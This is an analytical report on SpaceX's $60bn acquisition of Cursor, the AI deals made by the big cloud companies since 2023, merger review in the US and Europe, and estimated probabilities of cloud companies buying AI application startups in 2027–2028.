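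This formula protected Cursor's owners from a fall in SpaceX's share price. At $201 a share, a $60 billion purchase would have taken about 299 million shares. The price had dropped by the time the deal closed on 14 August, and SpaceX issued about 389 million, according to MENA Startup Digest's *SpaceX Completes $60B Acquisition of AI Coding Startup Cursor*. As a result, existing shareholders' portion of SpaceX shrank by about 3% instead of a little over 2%.

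The 389 million shares were worth about $53 billion at that day's price of $136.20. The difference from $60 billion could be due to a higher average share price in the preceding days or to staff share awards that SpaceX converted separately.

### Price as a multiple of revenue

Buyers often compare fast-growing software companies by dividing price by annualised revenue. When Cognition bought Windsurf, it said the business had $82 million of annual recurring revenue. OpenAI's $3 billion offer in May was about 37 times that figure. The multiple at the time was probably higher, because revenue from business customers was doubling every quarter.

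Estimates for Cursor vary. Granda used $2 billion in April 2026, Sacra's *SpaceX Buys Cursor to Own Coding Stack* estimated $4 billion by May, and Barchart gave $2.6 billion in June. The 2025 revenue figures in the table come partly from Asplund's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor*, also published by Sacra.

| Company and price | Amount | Annualised revenue | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windsurf, OpenAI's offer, May 2025 | $3bn | $82m (July) | 37 |
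| Cursor, funding round, May 2025 | $9bn | $200m (April) | 45 |
| Cursor, funding round, November 2025 | $29.3bn | Over $1bn | Under 29 |
| Cursor, unfinished funding round, April 2026 | $50bn | $2bn | 25 |
| Cursor, SpaceX's option, April 2026 | $60bn | $2bn | 30 |
| Cursor, merger agreement, June 2026 | $60bn | $2.6bn | 23 |
| Cursor, the same price on Sacra's estimate | $60bn | $4bn | 15 |

OpenAI was willing to pay a higher multiple of revenue for Windsurf than SpaceX paid for Cursor. But the two deals were a year apart, and in the spring of 2025 investors were paying an even higher multiple for Cursor. Multiples usually fall as a company grows, because doubling $82 million of revenue is much easier than doubling $2.6 billion.

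Fixing the price in April also helped SpaceX. If Barchart's figure is right, Cursor's revenue grew by 30% before the merger agreement while the price stayed at $60 billion.

Google paid $2.4 billion, 29 times Windsurf's revenue, but that multiple means little because Google bought none of the revenue. Google got engineers who could build a product similar to Cursor for about a twenty-fifth of what SpaceX paid for Cursor itself. SpaceX paid the difference for an established product, its users and its data.

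Revenue also overstates how much money a company keeps when much of it goes to suppliers. If Cursor paid half its revenue to model developers, the June price of 23 times revenue would be 46 times what remained. SpaceX can reduce those payments by moving customers to its own models, which makes Cursor worth more to SpaceX than to an investor without its own models.

### Why SpaceX bought Cursor and the hyperscalers did not

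SpaceX paid for Cursor entirely with its new shares, although it held $100 billion of cash and marketable securities, as Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026) reported in August. In early June, it had added a warning to its listing documents that it might issue "a significant amount of equity" for future deals, according to Fortune (2026).

SpaceX's high share price made the purchase financially attractive, though how much this influenced the company can only be inferred. Before the listing, Granda calculated that a $2 trillion valuation would be 125 times SpaceX's 2025 revenue. A company valued at 125 times revenue that uses its shares to buy another at 30 times revenue gives up a claim on 24 cents of its revenue for each dollar of revenue it acquires.

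Morningstar's *SpaceX* estimated that a SpaceX share was really worth about $62. At that value, the 389 million shares cost SpaceX's owners about $24 billion, or nine times Cursor's June revenue. Morningstar still judged the purchase roughly neutral for them, because it expected the added AI revenue to about offset the extra shares.

Payment in shares cannot be the whole explanation, because Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could also have paid in shares. Paying $60 billion in cash would have taken about 40% of their combined free cash flow for the year to June 2026.

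Dina writes that SpaceX's Grok had lagged its rivals, especially at writing code. SpaceX said it wanted Cursor's "distribution to expert software engineers", according to Associated Press' *SpaceX Buys AI Coding Startup Cursor for $60 Billion Amid AI Race* (2026). Granda called the deal an admission that xAI was far behind, since a company with competitive models would not need an outside team to train one on its own computers.

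Microsoft, Google and Amazon plausibly stayed out because they already had coding tools, but this is an inference. Each would have had to run Cursor beside its own tool (GitHub Copilot, Antigravity and Kiro, respectively) or close one of the two. The explanation fits Meta less well, because Meta had no established coding tool to protect.

SpaceX's computing capacity grew from 0.4 gigawatts to 1.4 gigawatts in the year to June, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). In the first quarter of 2026, its AI division spent $7.7 billion on capital projects and brought in $0.8 billion in revenue, according to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended version of its listing documents. Cory Johnson, an investment strategist quoted in Michigan Public's *SpaceX's revenue rises as its once-soaring stock price drifts back to Earth* (2026), said SpaceX had capacity to rent out because Grok had not impressed.

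But SpaceX could also rent the chips out. Cape Fear Advisors report in *SpaceX, Adding It Up* that Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for about 110,000 Nvidia processors and related equipment. At that rate, every 10,000 processors that SpaceX gives to Cursor cost it about $1 billion a year in lost rent. So spare capacity explains Cursor's interest in joining SpaceX better than it explains the high price SpaceX paid. Cursor needed a large, guaranteed supply of chips, and in the spring of 2026 the cloud companies were short of them.

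The antitrust explanation is mostly inference. SpaceX closed the purchase 59 days after signing, on the schedule it had announced, so regulators evidently raised no serious obstacle. No agency has had to decide whether Microsoft could buy Cursor, which would have been a much harder case because Microsoft already owns GitHub, VS Code and one of Cursor's main rivals. The concern would be weaker for Amazon, whose Kiro is much smaller. Antitrust might therefore explain why Microsoft didn't bid, but it is a weak explanation for why Amazon didn't.

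The sellers' wishes mattered too. Cursor had already refused OpenAI, so its founders might also have refused a hyperscaler with enough money. SpaceX offered them the chips they lacked and let Cursor keep its name.

### Cursor under SpaceX

Cursor has continued to act much like a separate company. It bought the startup Firetiger the day before its own sale closed, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal*. It has also worked with SpaceX on new Grok models, including Grok 4.6, which came out two days before the sale closed. Cursor told customers that SpaceX's chips would let it make stronger models that cost less to run.

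The largest change is in the models Cursor can offer. On 28 August, two weeks after the sale, OpenAI told SpaceX that it would end its contract to supply Cursor. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI proposed a shutoff date of 12 November and said it would not provide future models, including Astra. The contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership.

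OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service, and pointed out that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had broken them. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to stop supplying Cursor, which competes with its Codex, though it did not mention one in its statement.

According to *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* (Popular AI, 2026), programmers can still connect Cursor to OpenAI's models after the contract ends by using their own API key, an access code for an account they hold with OpenAI. But several of Cursor's most convenient features send requests through Cursor's own service, and a personal key cannot replace those features.

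This weakens one of Cursor's original advantages over Copilot, its quick access to every developer's new models. Granda had warned in April that SpaceX might end that access by steering Cursor towards Grok. OpenAI itself ended Cursor's access to its models, as Anthropic had partly done to Windsurf a year earlier.

Anthropic has more to lose from a dispute this time because it rents computing capacity from SpaceX. It therefore has a reason to keep supplying Claude to Cursor while it needs the chips, but it could still stop.

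According to The Next Web, another risk is that many companies are adopting free, open-source AI coding tools that send each task to the cheapest suitable model. If cost per task decides the competition, Cursor benefits from an owner with its own chips. But if customers can assemble such a tool themselves, they need Cursor less, and $60 billion looks like a high price.

SpaceX's results do not yet settle the question. Revenue in its AI division rose from $2.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $7.56 billion in the third, according to *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026). The third-quarter total combines Cursor with Grok, the social network X and computing leased to companies such as Anthropic, and SpaceX owned Cursor for only the last 48 days of the quarter. At annualised revenue of $2.6 billion to $4 billion, Cursor would have contributed about $340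 million to $530 million in that time, or roughly a tenth of the increase at most.

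## How likely the cloud companies are to buy AI application startups

Since the start of 2023, Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta have agreed to buy only one AI application company outright for $500 million or more. Meta bought that company, Manus, which makes an AI agent, but the Chinese government ordered Meta to undo the purchase. The four have put far more money into stakes in model labs. When they wanted an application startup, they usually hired its leaders without buying the company.

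### Large AI deals since 2023

The table lists the four companies' AI-related deals with a reported value of at least $500 million. Some of the stakes include money that the investor has promised but not yet paid.

| Buyer | Target | Layer | Form | Price | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Anthropic, 2023–26 | Model lab | Stake | About $18bn | 14.6%, without votes |
| Amazon | OpenAI, 2026 | Model lab | Stake | Up to $50bn | Minority stake |
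| Amazon | Decart, 2026 | Chip software | Purchase of software, with the team | About $7.5bn | Awaiting clearance |
| Microsoft | OpenAI, mostly 2023 | Model lab | Stake | $13bn | About 27% |
| Microsoft | Inflection, 2024 | Chatbot and models | Licence-and-hire | $650m | Team joined Microsoft AI |
| Microsoft | G42, 2024 | Cloud and AI services | Stake | $1.5bn | Minority stake |
| Microsoft | Anthropic, 2025 | Model lab | Stake | Up to $5bn | Minority stake |
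| Alphabet | Anthropic, 2023–26 | Model lab | Stake | About $33bn | 13.4%, without votes |
| Alphabet | Character.AI, 2024 | Chatbot | Licence-and-hire | About $2.7bn | Startup went bankrupt in 2026 |
| Alphabet | Wiz, agreed 2025 | Cloud security | Outright | $32bn | Closed in March 2026 |
| Alphabet | Windsurf, 2025 | Code editor | Licence-and-hire | About $2.4bn | Cognition bought the rest |
| Alphabet | Intersect, agreed 2025 | Power and data centres | Outright | $4.75bn | Due to close in early 2026 |
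| Alphabet | Mechanize, 2026 | Training tools for coding agents | Licence-and-hire | Over $1.5bn | Reportedly complete |
| Meta | Scale AI, 2025 | Training data | 49% stake, with its chief executive hired | About $14.3bn | Its founder leads Meta's AI work |
| Meta | Manus, 2025 | AI agent | Outright | Over $2bn | Undone in 2026 |

Seven of the 15 deals are stakes, four are licence-and-hire deals and three are purchases of whole companies. In the remaining deal, Amazon is buying Decart's software along with its team. The prices add up to about $188 billion, of which stakes make up 72% and the Manus deal 1%.

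Inflection, Character.AI, Windsurf and Manus were the four targets that mainly made applications. Together they cost less than $8 billion, and only Manus was acquired outright. OpenAI and Anthropic also sell applications, but none of the four cloud companies owns either lab. The larger outright purchases were of businesses that help run a cloud, such as security and electricity companies.

The list is probably incomplete, because companies often keep prices private. AWS, for example, bought the database company DuckLabs in 2026 (Whiting, 2026, *The 10 Biggest Tech M&A Deals In 2026 (So Far)*) but did not publish a price. The cut-off also leaves out Amazon's $330 million deal with Adept.

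### Google and Wiz

Wiz makes software that scans a company's cloud accounts for weaknesses, such as a database that anyone on the internet can open. It works on Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds as well as Google's. Google reportedly offered $23 billion for Wiz in 2024, which Wiz turned down, but Wiz accepted Google's offer of $32 billion in cash in March 2025.

Google's purchase of Wiz closed on 11 March 2026 and is the company's largest ever, according to Blake (2026), *Big Tech AI Acquisitions Surge With Google's $32B Wiz Deal*. Google presented it as a way to protect customers who run AI on several clouds. Wiz is therefore related to AI, but it isn't an AI application in the way that ChatGPT or Cursor is.

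The deal is good evidence that price alone does not stop a cloud company from buying. At its third-quarter rate, Alphabet spends $32 billion on capital projects in about two months. The deal is also evidence that a large company can get approval for such a purchase from regulators in both the United States and Europe. But Google had to wait almost a year to take over, and it had only a modest position in the market it was buying into. A company buying a competitor to its own leading product would face closer scrutiny from regulators.

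### Meta and Manus

Manus launched in March 2025 as an agent that browses the web and writes reports. Its parent company, Butterfly Effect, started in China in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. After raising $75 million in a round led by the American investor Benchmark, it closed its Chinese offices, laid off staff and moved to Singapore, according to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026). The move took it outside American limits on investment in Chinese AI companies.

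Meta bought Manus on 29 December 2025 for more than $2 billion, about four times its earlier valuation of $500 million. Manus had recently announced annualised revenue of more than $100 million, so Meta paid roughly 20 times revenue.

In spring 2026, Beijing blocked Meta's purchase of Manus on national security grounds, and China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, ordered Meta to unwind it. By June, Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems and told staff to phase the product out (Stan, 2026, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*). Manus's founders were then trying to raise $1 billion, about half of what Meta had paid, to buy the company back.

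The separation also affected Manus's users. In August the company told some of them to save their work because it would delete data they had created since the day Meta bought it (*Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026)). The founders have since resumed control, but the ownership is unsettled. China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026) mentions discussions that could make the Chinese company Tencent the largest shareholder.

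China blocked Meta's purchase of Manus even though Manus had moved to Singapore, which will make other American companies wary of startups with Chinese founders and technology. Most leading AI application startups have no such ties to China, so the block is weak evidence about whether Meta could buy an American one. Meta's decision to buy matters more for a forecast. Meta had no established agent of its own for Manus to compete with.

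### Amazon and Decart

On 23 November 2026 Amazon announced that it would buy the Decart Optimization Stack, software that helps AI models run faster and more cheaply on different kinds of chip, from the Israeli startup Decart. Decart's three founders and their researchers and engineers will join Amazon, which is not buying the startup's AI models. Amazon did not announce the price, but Bloomberg reported that it was about $7.5bn, according to *Amazon buys Decart’s AI tech and founders for about $7.5bn* (Dina, 2026). The deal still needs regulatory clearance.

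The software is worth more to a company that owns more chips. If Amazon spends $75 billion a year on AI chips and better software gets 10% more work out of them, the gain equals $7.5 billion of chips a year, which is the full price of the deal. An application startup would have to win customers before it could promise Amazon a similar return. Decart had worked with Amazon on its Trainium chips since 2025, so Amazon could judge the software before paying for it.

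Anthropic also explored buying Decart for about $6 billion but decided against it, and Nvidia declined to reopen its own talks, according to i24NEWS's *Amazon buys Decart's chip optimization technology for $7.5 billion* (2026).

The payment terms are unusual. Dina cites a report in the Israeli newspaper Globes that Amazon will pay in shares, depending on targets over five years, and that the founders stand to share $4.8 billion, almost two-thirds of the price.

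Five years is a long time to keep AI researchers. Noam Shazeer, whom Google brought back in the Character.AI deal, left for OpenAI in June 2026, less than two years later (Globes, 2026). David Luan of Adept stayed at Amazon for even less time. The Decart terms look designed to prevent such departures. They combine features of a purchase and a licence-and-hire deal, since Amazon gets to own the software but most of the money rewards people for staying.

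### Cash and prices

The four companies' combined free cash flow for the year to September 2026 would barely cover one purchase the size of Cursor. They also have many commitments to meet from future cash. Bloomberg's total for the four and Oracle, which covers data centres, leases and energy, is more than $3 trillion (Stanciuc, 2026, *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*).

A buyer short of cash is more likely to pay in shares, as SpaceX did for Cursor. Shares in Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell sharply after their October results, which made acquisitions paid for in new shares more expensive for their existing shareholders.

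Prices are the more serious obstacle. SpaceX paid 23 times annualised revenue for Cursor in June, on Barchart's estimate. At that multiple, an application startup bought for $10 billion would have annualised revenue of about $435 million. To give the buyer a 10% return, it would eventually have to earn $1 billion a year. At a 25% profit margin, that requires $4 billion of revenue, more than nine times what it has. A cloud company might manage that by selling the product to its existing customers, but it could also sell them a product it built itself.

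Hiring a team is also expensive, though it costs much less in total. Google discussed a deal worth more than $1.5 billion with Mechanize, a startup of about 35 people, according to Dina (2026) in *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup*. That is at least $43 million per employee, and Google planned to hire only some of them. Investors had valued Mechanize at $500 million in April.

智东西's *斥资超百亿元！谷歌被曝挖角AI编程团队，成立近一年* (2026) explains that Mechanize builds simulated software projects in which coding agents practise, along with tests that score their work. It doesn't make a coding assistant itself. Under the plan, Mechanize would remain a company and keep its technology, and Google would get a non-exclusive licence. In September, IT之家's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026) cited a Business Insider report that the deal was complete. Google is weak in coding tools, and it chose to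 improve its own models instead of buying a product with users.

### Rival buyers

A cloud company that wants an application startup now has to outbid buyers that were small or absent in 2023. SpaceX bought Cursor. OpenAI tried to buy Windsurf, and in 2025 it paid $6.5 billion in shares for the device startup io and $1.1 billion for Statsig, which makes software for testing products. Salesforce bought the data company Informatica for about $8 billion the same year and has also bought several small makers of AI agents. Anthropic, now a listed company, held cash at the end of September equal to about twice the four cloud companies' free cash flow for the year.

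Nvidia has been the busiest dealmaker. Besides its $20 billion Groq deal, it agreed to pay $12.9 billion for Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. *Nvidia pays $6bn for Poolside's model factory* (Dina, 2026) describes another licence-and-hire deal, made in August, in which Nvidia licensed the software that the coding startup Poolside uses to build models and hired 109 of its staff.

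Demand is strong enough that sellers can choose among buyers. In *Why Big Tech is Suddenly Paying Up for Startups*, Lessin describes bankers talking about a record nine potential buyers for OpenRouter, which helps customers switch between models. With nine bidders, a startup is more likely to be bought, but each bidder is unlikely to win unless it is willing to overpay.

The four companies can also get some of what they want without buying startups. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Microsoft to fund Mistral’s European AI expansion in multibillion-dollar deal* that Microsoft agreed in July to fund new computing capacity in Europe for the French model developer Mistral without taking new shares in it.

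### Access to models and copied features

A startup that depends on other companies' models can lose access to them when someone buys it or tries to. Anthropic restricted Windsurf's access to Claude while OpenAI was trying to buy Windsurf, and OpenAI decided to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX bought it.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft would probably run less risk than SpaceX or OpenAI of a model supplier cutting off a startup they had bought. Anthropic makes a large share of its sales through their clouds and needs their chips, so cutting off the startup could cost Anthropic more than the startup's business was worth. Microsoft also has a licence to use OpenAI's models through 2032. Meta has neither a large cloud business nor a similar licence, so a supplier would have less to lose by cutting off a startup it had bought.

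Competitors copy features quickly, which makes buying a startup less attractive. GitHub previewed its version of Cursor's multi-file editing within months, and in 2026 Anthropic released test versions of tools that resemble Word and Excel. Google's purchase of Wiz closed a year after it was agreed. A feature that set a startup apart when the buyer signed may be common by the time the buyer takes control. Licence-and-hire deals avoid this delay, which is one reason they suit AI. Google released Antigravity four months after hiring Windsurf's leaders.

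A startup's customers, contracts and usage data last longer than its lead on features. Blake cites a Menlo Ventures finding that companies bought 76% of their AI tools in 2025, up from 53% the year before, and built the rest themselves. If companies keep buying, a startup with long contracts will still have value after rivals match its features. Cursor's falling share among developers in 2026 suggests that individual users can leave quickly when they aren't bound by contracts.

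### American merger review in late 2026

After two companies report a large merger, they normally wait 30 days before completing it. If the agency reviewing it wants more information, it issues a "second request" for documents, which usually adds months. The agency has to persuade a judge to stop the merger.

The Justice Department has made merger review lighter by offering a targeted second request and a model timetable. Lawyers at the firm Paul Weiss see this as a commercially friendly break with the previous administration, according to Law360's *Assessing DOJ Antitrust's New, Faster Merger Review Option*. The Federal Trade Commission, which used to bring some merger cases before its own in-house judges, has decided to challenge mergers only in federal court. Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, warned companies that resisting the change could make "your life more difficult", according to Law360's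 *FTC's Ferguson*.

The best test of this approach is Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face. Reuters reported in October that the Justice Department was asking whether the deal would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use the site to hurt rivals (Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*). Nvidia has promised to keep Hugging Face open to everyone and expects to close the deal in the first half of 2027. The questions add to a long investigation of Nvidia that began under President Biden. Officials are also reportedly examining whether Nvidia arranged its Groq deal to avoid a merger review.

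The inquiry is not a lawsuit, and the department said it would keep prioritising the advance of AI. But the same question would apply to the cloud companies, because Google controls the search page, Microsoft the office suite and Amazon a marketplace for business software. If one of them bought an application startup, officials could ask whether it would use the platform it controls to favour its new product and disadvantage competing ones. SpaceX controlled nothing comparable when it bought Cursor, and that deal closed in 59 days.

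Lawyers disagree about how strict the agencies have become. In *Can Your Deal Withstand Heightened FTC and DOJ “Killer Acquisition” Scrutiny?*, Hoppe (2026) says regulators increasingly suspect that large companies buy AI startups to remove a future rival. He advises companies to agree in advance how to share the risk, such as through a fee the buyer pays if the deal collapses. Hoppe's firm sells advice on such deals, so it benefits if clients worry. Officials appear to want quick approvals for most mergers and a closer look at those involving companies that already control a market, which would explain both the faster procedures and the questions to Nvidia.

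### Europe and Britain

The European Commission can prohibit a merger, and the companies must then go to court to overturn the decision. In the United States, the government must go to court to block a merger. A startup with small European sales can fall outside the EU's merger rules, as Inflection did, but Germany and Austria also use the price of a deal to decide whether to review it.

As gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act, the four companies must tell the Commission about every planned purchase in the digital sector, whatever its size. In Britain, companies with strategic market status must report deals worth at least £25 million that have a link to the country. This rule already covers Google, and it would cover Microsoft if the CMA confirms its proposal.

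These rules make a large purchase slower and riskier but still possible, since the Commission approved Google's purchase of Wiz without conditions. They are a bigger obstacle for Microsoft and Google than for Amazon, because Microsoft's and Google's office software and search would make officials worry about favouritism.

### Whether strict review deters startup sales

The economist Susan Woodward argued in CCIA's *Antitrust Enforcement Over-deters Acquisitions, Squeezing Smaller Startups and Venture Capital Investors* (2025) that American officials discouraged acquisitions between mid-2021 and 2024 by making the review process itself a punishment. She calls the result a "merger tax". By her account, startups too small to list their shares lost their main way of repaying investors, buyers paid lower prices, more startups closed and venture funds earned less. She expected AI startups to suffer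 in particular because they made up a third of venture deals in 2023.

CCIA is a trade association for technology companies, and its members included Amazon, Google and Meta when it published the study. All three gain from lighter merger review. That is no reason to dismiss the findings, but startup sales would have dropped in the period Woodward studied whoever the officials were, because interest rates rose steeply from 2022 and startup valuations fell.

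Events since then only weakly support the idea that strict officials held back the largest buyers. The administration changed in January 2025, yet PitchBook's count of acquisitions by the largest technology companies was still low in 2026. Woodward's argument also concerns smaller startups. A company worth more than $5 billion can usually raise private money or go public if a buyer backs out, so its owners have less to fear from a long review.

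### Estimates for 2027 and 2028

The record since 2023 gives a starting point for estimating how likely each kind of deal is. If deals happen independently and at a steady rate, four deals in four years imply an average of two over the next two years and an 86% chance (1 − e⁻²) of at least one.

This method fails for events that have never happened, because it assigns them a probability of zero. Laplace's rule of succession avoids this by adding one imaginary year with a large purchase and one without to the record. With no large purchase in four years, the rule gives a chance of 1 in 6 for 2027, and 1 in 7 for 2028 if 2027 passes without one. The chance that both years pass without one is 5/6 × 6/7, or 71%, so the chance of at least one is 29%. The rule tends to overestimate the chance of rare events. Adding half a year of each kind instead lowers the 29% to 18%.

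The estimates below cover Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta combined. They include acquisition agreements signed by the end of 2028, even if regulators later block them.

| Deal in 2027–2028 | Deals in 2023–2026 | Chance from the record alone | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outright purchase of an AI application company above $5bn | 0 | 18–29% | 25% |
| Outright purchase of an AI application company at $500m–$5bn | 1 | 39% | 40% |
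| Licence-and-hire deal of $500m or more with any AI startup | 4 | 86% | 85% |
| Licence-and-hire deal of $500m or more with an application startup | 3 | 78% | 70% |
| At least one outright purchase of an AI application startup below $500m | Several | About 98% | 97% |

The estimate for a purchase above $5 billion stays within the range from the historical record because some changes since 2023 make a purchase more likely and others make it less likely. Few application startups were worth $5 billion in 2023, and many more are now. American merger review is faster, and the cloud companies can pay in shares. But they have less cash, more rivals are bidding, and they can get a team for far less by licensing a startup's technology and hiring its staff. Microsoft looked at Cursor and made no offer. The estimate could easily be ten percentage points too high or too low.

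The chance would be much higher than 25% if any AI-related business counted. The four companies agreed to two purchases above $5 billion in four years, Wiz and the Decart software. That rate implies a 63% chance of another in the next two years. The gap between the two estimates reflects what the companies have chosen to buy.

The 40% estimate for purchases between $500 million and $5 billion is calculated from a single case, Manus, so it is little more than a guess. China's order is not a reason to lower the estimate for startups outside China.

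Licence-and-hire deals are the most likely kind of large transaction. American officials warned in March that such deals might need to be reported, but the Mechanize and Poolside deals still went ahead afterwards. The estimate for application startups is lower than the record suggests because the latest deals have been with companies that help to train models, and because a lawsuit over Groq could slow these deals down. Even then, companies could report a deal and go ahead with it.

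The estimate for small purchases starts from PitchBook's count of 12 acquisitions in 2026, across all kinds of business. If only a sixth of them were AI application startups, the same rate would give four in 2027–2028 and make at least one about 98% likely. Recent examples suggest a higher rate. In the second half of 2025, Amazon bought Bee, which makes a wearable assistant, and Meta bought PlayAI, which makes AI voices, and Limitless, which makes a device that records conversations. At least three such purchases in 2027–2028 are about 80% likely.

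Published forecasts tend to name possible targets, as PitchBook's does, or describe a general trend. Hanselman and Daly's view of the cloud companies' cash is a reason to estimate a lower likelihood of acquisitions, and Lessin's account of big companies paying more for startups is a reason to estimate a higher one.

The best reason to change these estimates should come in the first half of 2027. If the Justice Department lets Nvidia buy Hugging Face because Nvidia promises to keep it open, a cloud company could make the same promise about an application, and the chance of a purchase above $5 billion would rise to perhaps 35%. If the department sues, 15% would be more reasonable, and more of the money would probably go into hiring. A sharp fall in startup prices would move some targets below $5 billion and make purchases in the middle range more likely.
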